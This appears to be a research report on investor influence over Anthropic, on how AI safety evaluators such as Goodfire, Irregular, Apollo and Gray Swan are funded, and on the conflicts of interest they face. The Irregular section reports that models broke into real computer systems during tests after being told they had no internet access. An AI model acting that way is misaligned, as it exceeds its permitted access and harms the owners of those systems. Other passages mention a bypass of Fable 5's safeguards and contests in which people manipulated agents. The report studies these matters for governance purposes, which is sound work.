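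Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

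To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports.

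### A safety warning or a conflict of interest?

Amazon had reasons unrelated to its shares for raising the alarm. It runs computers for banks, hospitals and government agencies, which attackers could target with a model that helps them hack. Once Jassy knew about the weakness, keeping quiet would also have been risky, because officials might have blamed Amazon if somebody had used it. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

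Amazon's other interests are grounds for suspicion. It sells its own AI models, and four months earlier it had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The government's order applied only to Anthropic. Jassy must also have known that Anthropic and the administration got on badly, so he could have guessed that a warning might have large consequences.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic makes deliberate sabotage unlikely. A 5% fall from the September value of its Anthropic holdings would have cost Amazon $12 billion. OpenAI's value would have had to rise by nearly a quarter for Amazon to recover that loss on its OpenAI stake. GeekWire calls Amazon's position "potentially awkward", and Amazon engineers joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

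A less dramatic conflict of interest is more plausible. Amazon wants good relations with the US government, which is a large customer and a regulator, and Anthropic was in open conflict with that government. Jassy could have helped Amazon by being useful to officials, even if this hurt Anthropic for a while. No published evidence shows that he reasoned this way, and it is unclear whether he expected the order.

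Amazon can be criticized for going to officials so soon. Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it weeks to produce a fix before they publish. Amazon did tell Anthropic, but Jassy spoke to the Treasury secretary only two days after Fable's release. On the other hand, the usual delay is meant to keep flaws from attackers, and telling a government in confidence does not make them public.

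The call was also only part of the reason for the order. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic over its list of organisations with access to an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

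Amazon tested a product and told the authorities what it had found, as any large customer could have done, without using any shareholder rights. Its stake in Anthropic may have made the warning more convincing, because Amazon stood to lose money by giving it. The model came back with tighter safeguards, the opposite of what people usually fear from investors. It is doubtful that those safeguards made anyone safer if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

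The two companies were still working together in July, when they were drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Microsoft, Google and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Under Anthropic's proposal, a bypass scores higher if it adds more to what existing tools can do, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use and is easier to find. The weakness that Amazon reported would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's experiments are accurate. A shared scale would make it harder for anyone, including an investor, to present a minor flaw as a national emergency.

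Investors could also have asked for access to Anthropic's most restricted models. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 12 organisations to receive Mythos in April, but this could be explained by how many other businesses depend on their systems. The role of SK Telecom, the South Korean investor, is harder to judge. According to several news accounts, it was the company the US government wanted removed from the Mythos list over suspected ties to China. SK said the suspicion was baseless, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the telecommunications firm the government had named. None of these accounts suggests that SK Telecom got access because it owned shares.

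### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will match its safeguards to its models' abilities. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay by Tech Trenches, says this was the only commitment in the policy that bound the company.

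Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. The newsletter Memorandum reports that independent evaluators thought this standard much harder to trigger. If a rival were slightly ahead, Anthropic could continue even with a model it considered dangerous. The new version also introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain safety goals that the company publishes and grades itself against.

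Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to Time. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes him as saying that promising to stop alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He said the new policy renewed the company's commitment to safety, because a pause by one careful developer would leave the less careful ones in front. Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level, governments had become less willing to regulate AI, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements by itself.

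The reasoning about competitors predates the 2026 policy. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Amodei made a similar argument in his 2025 message about Gulf money.

An earlier change was more closely tied to a product release. In May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model. The standard required protection against theft of the model's weights, but the new wording no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. The old standard may have been unrealistic, since few companies can stop a determined insider, but the timing also makes it look as if Anthropic changed the rule to fit its launch schedule.

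Investors could conceivably have pressed for the 2026 change. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge, and a pause could have cost the new shareholders a great deal. However, in their accounts of the change, neither Kaplan nor the critics mention an investor asking for it. Investors had also elected only one of the six directors then on Anthropic's board, so they could not have forced the change.

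Competition is enough to explain the decision, but that competition depends on investors. Anthropic and its rivals can train larger models every few months only because investors give them the money. Funding a developer's competitors therefore has much the same effect as asking the developer to hurry. Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A departing employee named Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work of Anthropic's staff is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to the news site The State of AI.

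Anthropic was still willing to hold back a product after it changed the policy. In April 2026, it announced that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, even though it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the decision could benefit the company in the long run. In May, investors bought $65 billion of new shares. Restricting Mythos was a much smaller sacrifice than the pause in training that Anthropic had once promised, because it limited sales for only about two months, until Fable 5 offered the same underlying technology with safeguards.

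### What Anthropic told shareholders about the cost of safety

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic says people inside the company share. Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

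Anthropic stated on the cover page that it has a duty to balance profit with the public benefit, so a shareholder who sues over a costly delay will have trouble claiming not to have known about that duty.

Anthropic had already lost customers over one safety choice by then. The company required its customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to misuse Fable 5. Many businesses dislike storing confidential material with a supplier, and Anthropic admitted in June that the rule "carries real costs". Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus also discusses the problem, and he lists it among several possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

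Speaking publicly about safety also carries risks for Anthropic. The company warns that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that officials might treat it worse than its rivals in contracts or visa decisions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it nevertheless expects to continue. This is a fairly strong statement to make to prospective shareholders, especially after the Pentagon dispute and the June order.

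Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and concludes that it played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) points out that only weeks earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, but would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other companies to do the same.

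He also finds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving AI. Shareholders have therefore read both that the company may give up profit for safety and that its business depends on automating AI research quickly, which its critics consider one of the most dangerous things it could do. If the two conflict, shareholders who want more speed and those who want more caution can cite the same document.

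### How strong is the evidence of pressure?

The investors' attempt to settle the Pentagon dispute is the only documented case of investor pressure on Anthropic, and the evidence for it depends on unnamed sources. Amazon's contact with the government is much better documented, but its purpose is poorly documented.

| Evidence | Episode | What investors did | Did Anthropic change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
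| Documented pressure | Pentagon dispute | Some urged a settlement and contacted officials | It softened its tone but kept both exceptions |
| Plausible pressure | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon reported a weakness to the government | Yes, on the government's orders |
| Plausible pressure | Cautious wording of the prospectus | No known request, but Anthropic wanted them to buy shares | Mowshowitz thinks it played down its willingness to pay for safety |
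| No evidence | End of the pause pledge | No known request | Yes, and it gave competition as a main reason |
| No evidence | Early access to Mythos | Two investors were among the first users | No known change in favour of investors |

None of the accounts mentions an investor threatening to withhold chips or a promised payment, although Amazon and Google could use their supply contracts to apply such pressure. Both known interventions became public because the US government was involved and people on several sides then talked to reporters. If an investor persuaded Amodei by phone to release a model a month early, the public would probably not find out.

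## How are smaller AI safety companies funded, and can they stay independent?

Safety companies check frontier developers' work from outside, but many depend on those developers for fees. Developers have also begun to invest in safety companies and to try to buy them. The sums are small for Anthropic or OpenAI, but a single contract or offer can matter a great deal to a safety company.

### What safety companies sell

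Besides interpretability tools, safety companies sell testing, security and monitoring. Testing firms attack a model to find out how it can misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. Security firms measure how well a model can hack, and they help its developer contain it. Monitoring firms sell software that tracks what AI agents do and flags or blocks dangerous actions.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a safety firm that sells only to them has few customers. Businesses that use AI agents are a much larger market. Marius Hobbhahn (2026) argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that safety could become a huge industry, as computer security did. He puts security at 5% to 10% of the IT market. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models and sells monitoring software, so he would benefit if the safety industry grew.

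Hobbhahn's argument depends on whether lessons from ordinary customers carry over to much more powerful systems. A monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a company's database might later catch an agent working against its own developer. If few lessons carry over, selling products is a distraction. He thinks theoretical research and most governance work have no suitable customers and belong in nonprofits.

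He also worries about "getting pulled sideways". A firm might start by selling safety tests to developers, who then ask for tests of what their models can do, or for exercises for training them. That work pays better, and its founders can always tell themselves that the profits will fund more safety research. One reader of the essay replied that start-ups usually find a profitable product by changing direction, so founders should build whatever sells and return to safety with more money. But by then the firm has investors and staff who joined for the other business.

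| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Goodfire | $50 million | undisclosed | Menlo Ventures |
| September 2025 | Irregular | $80 million over two rounds | $450 million (reported) | Sequoia and Redpoint |
| January 2026 | Apollo Research | undisclosed | undisclosed | 50Y |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital |
| September 2026 | Irregular | in progress | $1.5 billion (reported) | Thrive and Greenoaks |

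### Goodfire, between Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among several investors that joined Menlo in the round. Longterm Wiki describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the 2026 round, does not name Anthropic in its investor list, though the list ends with "and others". If Anthropic did not invest in that round, its stake shrank by roughly a tenth.

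OpenAI became interested in buying Goodfire after its own models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff tried to work out what had gone wrong. They considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

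In November Goodfire, which Anthropic partly owns, agreed to send researchers to work inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. They will monitor and help debug training runs and study the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Goodfire also works with scientific partners, including the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic used a genetic AI model to predict the effects of 4.2 million DNA variants. Work like this makes the company less dependent on developers. It could also be an example of the sideways pull that Hobbhahn describes, although he expects many interpretability methods to work on any kind of model.

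### Irregular and the tests that escaped

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular (2025) reported millions of dollars in annual revenue and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers it works with. It raised $80 million in two rounds only weeks apart, according to CTech. In *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*, Brandom (2025) reported a $450 million valuation, citing a source close to the deal.

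In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests that Irregular set up. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a configuration error that the company fixed the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

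Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular would not say in August whether the same flaw had affected other clients. By late September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) had named Google as another customer involved. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but the only reason it gave was a continuing investigation. The public learned about this outside tester's failures mainly from the developers that had hired it.

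The incidents do not seem to have put investors off, as the new valuation is more than three times the previous one. *הסטארט-אפ שהמודלים "ברחו לו" בדרך לגיוס בשווי של 1.5 מיליארד ד'* (גלעד, 2026) names Thrive Capital and Greenoaks as the leaders of the round. Thrive is one of OpenAI's main investors, and Greenoaks led the 2025 funding of Safe Superintelligence.

### Gray Swan's tie to OpenAI

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming and protection for AI systems. It also runs public competitions that award prizes for getting past a model's safeguards. In one 2025 contest, which the UK's AI Security Institute helped organise, participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Such a crowd can find weaknesses that a small in-house team would miss.

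Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. He was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The committee also hears complaints from other evaluators who disagree with OpenAI about access or redactions. Kolter's knowledge of testing suits him to the committee, but he would have an obvious conflict of interest if it had to judge Gray Swan's work or a competitor's. He could step aside in such a case.

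### Apollo Research, from charity to company

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developer. It began in 2023 as a nonprofit project and was funded partly by grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* records a $2.18 million grant in May 2024 from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its tests was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. In his essay, Hobbhahn also points to the cost of computing. He expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, which is more than four times the 2024 grant even at the low end. He also thinks venture investors generally move faster than donors.

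Charities that become companies can transfer donors' money to investors by selling their research for less than it is worth. To avoid this, Apollo Research had an outside firm value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that amount. The company also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the speed of AI progress. A second mission director will join when the board grows to six. Mission directors will still hold only a third of the seats, so the other directors can outvote them, whereas Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of its board.

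Apollo then built Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents, and tested monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it announced it would focus on running evaluations inside AI companies instead of testing their monitors from outside. Six of its staff began a four-month project at OpenAI the following month.

Conjecture, another London company, had tried to combine safety research with business from the start. It raised venture money in 2022, including some from Sam Bankman-Fried, and planned to sell products to fund its research on controlling AI. Apollo used grants to establish its research and reputation before it took on shareholders.

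### Investors who want safety and a return

Some funds invest in companies that they think will make AI safer. Juniper Ventures bought shares in Goodfire and Apollo. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, also backed Apollo through his fund SAIF, which began with investments of about $100,000 each. Halcyon runs both a grant-making nonprofit and a venture fund. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, invests through Metaplanet Holdings and donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several advisers score each applicant and a computer program combines their preferences.

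A grant-maker mainly considers whether the work is worth doing, while a safety fund must also consider whether someone will pay for it and whether the fund can sell its shares later. These requirements rule out much useful research, but unlike a grant, the money can be reinvested in another company after a successful sale. The fund also has little control after investing. B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million round, and Juniper was one of at least eight other investors, so Juniper could hardly stop Goodfire from changing direction.

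The available funding can determine what kind of organisation a founder creates. Luthien, which works on controlling coding agents, stopped being a nonprofit partly because Seldon Lab, a programme for safety start-ups, accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien was also waiting for the US tax authorities to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. Hobbhahn suggests a more neutral arrangement, in which funders pay for six months of exploration and their money then becomes either a donation or shares, depending on what the founders learn.

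Disclosed funding rounds give a minimum for how much money has gone into safety companies. Goodfire and Irregular together raised $280 million in rounds they announced between April 2025 and February 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34.3 million in a 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*, and Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals that year. The two companies therefore raised nearly four times as much as these two large grant programs offered together.

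This comparison leaves out many smaller companies and donors, so it can't give the ratio for the whole field. It also overstates how much more safety research the companies can do, because investors' money has to last several years and pays for salespeople and product engineers as well as researchers.

### How investors get their money back

Most start-ups that succeed end up selling themselves to a larger company, and security firms are natural buyers because they already sell to the businesses that need protection from AI failures. AI developers buy them too, often for their staff:

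- **Robust Intelligence:** Cisco bought this company, which tested AI models for weaknesses, in 2024. Its technology became part of a Cisco product called AI Defense.
- **Humanloop:** Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team in August 2025. The London company shut down its platform for evaluating AI applications the next month, and customers had to move elsewhere.
- **Promptfoo:** OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy this maker of security-testing tools. It planned to build them into its platform for business agents and keep the free version available.

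In October 2026 OpenAI was also in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

A sale can spread a safety tool to far more users than a start-up could reach. Cisco has little reason to favour one AI developer's models over another's. But when a developer buys a testing company, customers who want an independent check on that developer's models have to find another supplier, even if the tools work as well as before. A developer may also want only the company's staff, as in the Humanloop case.

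### When the developer pays the examiner

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year and one developer pays $2 million of it. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client from 10% to 40%, the report costs the evaluator an expected $600,000 a year. This gives the evaluator a reason to soften its conclusions even if the developer never asks it to, and it can do so without writing anything false, for example by ending the search for problems a week early.

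Evaluators have a reason to resist pressure to write lenient reports, because developers pay them partly for their credibility, and a firm known for leniency has little. But this incentive only works if outsiders can tell that a report was lenient, and they may not find out until something goes wrong.

A small shareholding such as Anthropic's in Goodfire creates less temptation to bias findings than a large contract would. Anthropic can't dictate Goodfire's findings, and a favorable report on Claude would add little to the value of its Goodfire shares. The stake could still make other developers reluctant to share secrets with Goodfire, although OpenAI evidently accepted that risk.

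The hope of selling the whole company is a larger temptation. A one-in-ten chance of another $5 billion offer would be worth about $375 million to Goodfire's shareholders, measured as a gain over the February valuation. Founders who wanted such an offer would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI. Goodfire turned down the first offer, which is some evidence that its founders care about things other than money.

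Investors in evaluators often have far more money in AI developers. Menlo and Lightspeed own shares in Goodfire, and each has a stake in Anthropic worth about $25 billion. If one of them owned a tenth of Goodfire at the February valuation, a 0.5% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost it as much as losing its whole Goodfire investment. No public evidence suggests that either firm has tried to influence Goodfire's research. Banning developers from investing in evaluators would not remove this conflict, because the venture firms are separate companies.

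Goodfire will help OpenAI debug and align models during training, so it would be checking its own work if it also judged the finished models.

### Access matters as much as money

In November 2026, Apollo, Goodfire and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, agreed to assess OpenAI's models from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access".

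Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Even so, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists several ways in which OpenAI controls the work:

- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.
- Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
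- OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from the report.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo works under similar limits. It can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

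EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Working with OpenAI has not stopped Apollo from criticizing it publicly, though the criticism did not get Apollo the access it wanted.

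### Lessons from auditors and rating agencies

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work.

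Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and since the 1970s borrowers have paid most of the agencies' fees. A bank selling mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Moody's also used poor models of the housing market, so fees were only part of the cause.

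AI evaluators are in a weaker position than auditors. A listed company must open its books to an auditor, and accounting rules define what a correct report looks like. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to give outsiders access. There is also no agreed test for whether a model is scheming, so an evaluator that finds no scheming may be right, may have missed it, or may have been too lenient.

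### Proposed remedies

Apollo already follows several rules from other industries. It asks for a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on results, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the developer, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it tests or expects to test.

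| Remedy | Who uses it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fees that do not depend on results | Apollo | The client can hire someone else next time |
| No investment from developers under test | Apollo | Venture firms may own shares in both companies |
| No payment from the developer | Transluce, in its pilot | The work needs donors, and the developer still controls access |
| Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods | OpenAI's assessment programme | Disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it |
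| The right to describe limits publicly | Apollo and Transluce | Readers learn that evidence is missing but cannot see it |
| Testing by government | UK AI Security Institute | Developers may withhold access or ignore the findings |

Government testers need a developer's cooperation, though not its money. Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI had no obligation to follow the institute's advice.

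The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. Economists including Esther Duflo ran an experiment with 473 factories. In the treatment group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less.

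AI developers could pay into a similar fund, which would then choose the evaluators. A regulator would probably have to compel them to pay, as the Gujarat authorities could with factories. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than of a model's hidden intentions. Few organisations have the skills to test frontier models, so random assignment would often send the same evaluator back to the same developer.

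## What does research on corporate investors and public benefit companies predict?

Start-ups were taking money from potential competitors long before AI developers did, and researchers have studied many of these deals. They mostly explain who invests and on what terms. It is harder to measure whether a company with a social purpose keeps that purpose after raising the money, so researchers rely more on theory and a few cases for that question.

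### When founders accept a competitor's money

*A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models an entrepreneur who can raise money from a venture fund or an operating company. The operating company can offer useful help, but it may lose business if the start-up succeeds. This conflict would disappear if a contract could specify all the help in advance, but no contract can cover every detail, such as how quickly a cloud company's engineers fix a fault. Founders therefore have to consider what the investor will want to do later.

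The founders' best choice of investor depends on how their product affects the corporate investor's business. If the product increases demand for what the corporation sells, they should take the corporation's money. If it competes mildly with the corporation's business, they do better with a venture fund. If it competes strongly, they should take money from both, with the fund as lead investor and the corporation as a passive one.

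Google gains from Claude's success through its stake in Anthropic, but loses when Claude takes business from Gemini. If delivering chips early added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, Google's 13.4% stake would gain $1.34 billion. Google would still benefit from delivering early if a stronger Claude cost Gemini $1 billion in profit. If it cost Gemini $2 billion, Google would do better to deliver late, unless its profit on the chips covered the difference. A venture fund with the same stake would not have this conflict. Anthropic's funding in 2023 and 2024 resembled Hellmann's arrangement for a strong competitor, since venture firms led the rounds and Google held shares without votes, though most of the money came from Google and Amazon.

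Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008), in *Swimming with sharks*, studied when founders accept a partner that might exploit them, using data on 4,077 funding rounds of 701 American technology start-ups between 1979 and 2003. Operating companies took part in about one round in five. The table shows how much more likely these companies were to invest when each factor rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much values vary within a sample.

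| Factor | Change in the probability of corporate investment |
|---|---|
| Larger funding round | +10% |
| Greater need for manufacturing | +4% |
| Later funding round | +4% |
| Industry where secrecy protects inventions well | +2% |
| Industry where patents protect inventions well | no clear effect |
| Greater need for marketing | no clear effect |

Katila and colleagues conclude that founders accept investment from large companies when they need something only such a company can provide and can protect themselves from it. Waiting until the product is finished helps protect them, because a finished product is harder to copy or redirect than an idea. The evidence that a need for money leads founders to accept these investors is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured that need by the size of the funding round, but a round may also be large because a rich company joined it.

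Anthropic needed corporate investment and took Google's money before it had released Claude to the public. Instead of waiting, it relied on other defences, such as keeping the model's weights from its investors and giving them no votes or board seats.

Refusing a board seat may protect the investor too. Corporate investors told Katila and colleagues they often preferred not to have one, because a director owes duties to the start-up that could conflict with the investor's own plans. Amazon had no one on Anthropic's board, so its chief executive could call officials in June 2026 to warn them about Fable 5 without having to consider such a duty.

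Start-ups also seem to be more cautious with corporate investors that compete with them than with those that don't. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, a study of companies that went public with corporate backing, found that insiders gave competing investors less power on the board and kept more seats for themselves. These start-ups also obtained higher valuations. Anthropic followed the pattern on control, but not clearly on valuation. Google's first $300 million bought about 10% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion, lower than the one venture investors accepted a few months later.

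### The fear of copying

An investor usually wants to see an invention before paying for it, but an investor in the same industry could then copy it. In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) tested how this problem affects funding, using 1,646 young start-ups that raised money in the 1990s. A company was less likely to invest in a start-up from its own industry where the law protected inventions poorly, and more likely to do so where protection was strong. This suggests that many useful partnerships never form because founders are afraid to show their work. The study does not show how often investors copied inventions.

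The result seems to predict few partnerships between AI developers and their competitors, because patents do little to protect training methods and researchers take what they know with them when they change laboratories. Yet Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic.

These developers most likely accepted the risk because they badly needed computing power. A finished model is also easier to protect than an idea, because the developer can withhold the file containing its weights. Anthropic withheld its weights, whereas OpenAI shared GPT-4's with Microsoft. If Dushnitsky and Shaver's reasoning applies, OpenAI took the greater risk.

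### Why operating companies invest, and when they stop

Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* finds that companies tend to start venture investing after their own innovation has weakened. They choose start-ups that work on similar technology but have knowledge they lack, and close their venture divisions when their own innovation recovers. An AI developer with such an investor should expect the funding to stop once the investor's own models improve.

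Google has not behaved this way. It bought more Anthropic shares in November 2026 while selling Gemini to many of Anthropic's customers. Learning from Anthropic may have been one of Google's early motives, but Google now also expects large payments from Anthropic for computing, which would give it a reason to keep investing even if it had nothing left to learn.

That may make corporate investors more patient than venture funds. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that an investor with business reasons for supporting a start-up finds it harder to stop funding a failing project. Founders know this, so a threat to withdraw is less convincing. This weakness could help a safety-focused developer. If a long delay made Anthropic less profitable, Amazon would still want to keep its chips in use. But a patient supplier may also keep paying for expansion when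 a stricter investor would have questioned the cost. Google partly avoids the problem of unconvincing threats because its revenue milestones let it defer a payment without making one.

### How Anthropic differs from the start-ups in these studies

The average round in Katila and colleagues' sample was about $4 million. Anthropic's Series H was more than 16,000 times as large. One founder told the researchers that corporate investors "don't care about valuation" because they invest for access to technology, which was plausible when a stake was tiny compared with the investor's business. By September 2026, Amazon's Anthropic holdings were worth more than ten times its quarterly profit, so Amazon has to care about Anthropic's valuation. This should make Amazon less willing to harm Anthropic, and more interested in its growth, than the older studies imply.

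The older start-ups also had more choice. Katila and colleagues chose to study companies that could attract several kinds of investor, so founders who feared a large company could often go to a venture fund instead. No venture fund can supply gigawatts of computing, so Anthropic could choose only among a few very large suppliers. It reduced the danger by signing with several of them. In the older sample, only a quarter of the rounds with corporate money had more than one corporate investor.

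Anthropic's trust and its founders, who have special votes, also jointly control its board, while the start-ups in the older studies usually had to bargain with their investors over each board seat. Anthropic's corporate investors therefore have fewer formal ways to influence it, which leaves supply contracts as their main source of power. Studies of board seats and share terms provide little evidence about that power.

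### Do venture investors avoid public benefit corporations?

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that investors do fund PBCs, even though a PBC's directors may give up some profit for a public purpose. It identified 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019, in 707 rounds worth more than $2.5 billion. Nine of the ten investors that took part in the most valuable deals were ordinary profit-seeking ones, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

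These investors may still have been cautious, since the median later-stage round was $5 million for a PBC and $21 million for an ordinary company. Dorff and colleagues suspect that investors mostly chose businesses they liked and tolerated the PBC form.

Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, used a much larger dataset and found a more favourable picture.

| | Dorff and colleagues | Chen and Mezzanotti |
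|---|---|---|
| Companies | 295 PBCs that raised money | All 5,588 PBCs incorporated in Delaware, compared with ordinary companies |
| Period | 2013 to 2019 | 2013 to 2024 |
| Average investment in a PBC | $7.2 million | $20.3 million |
| Average investment in an ordinary company | $16.5 million | $18.8 million |

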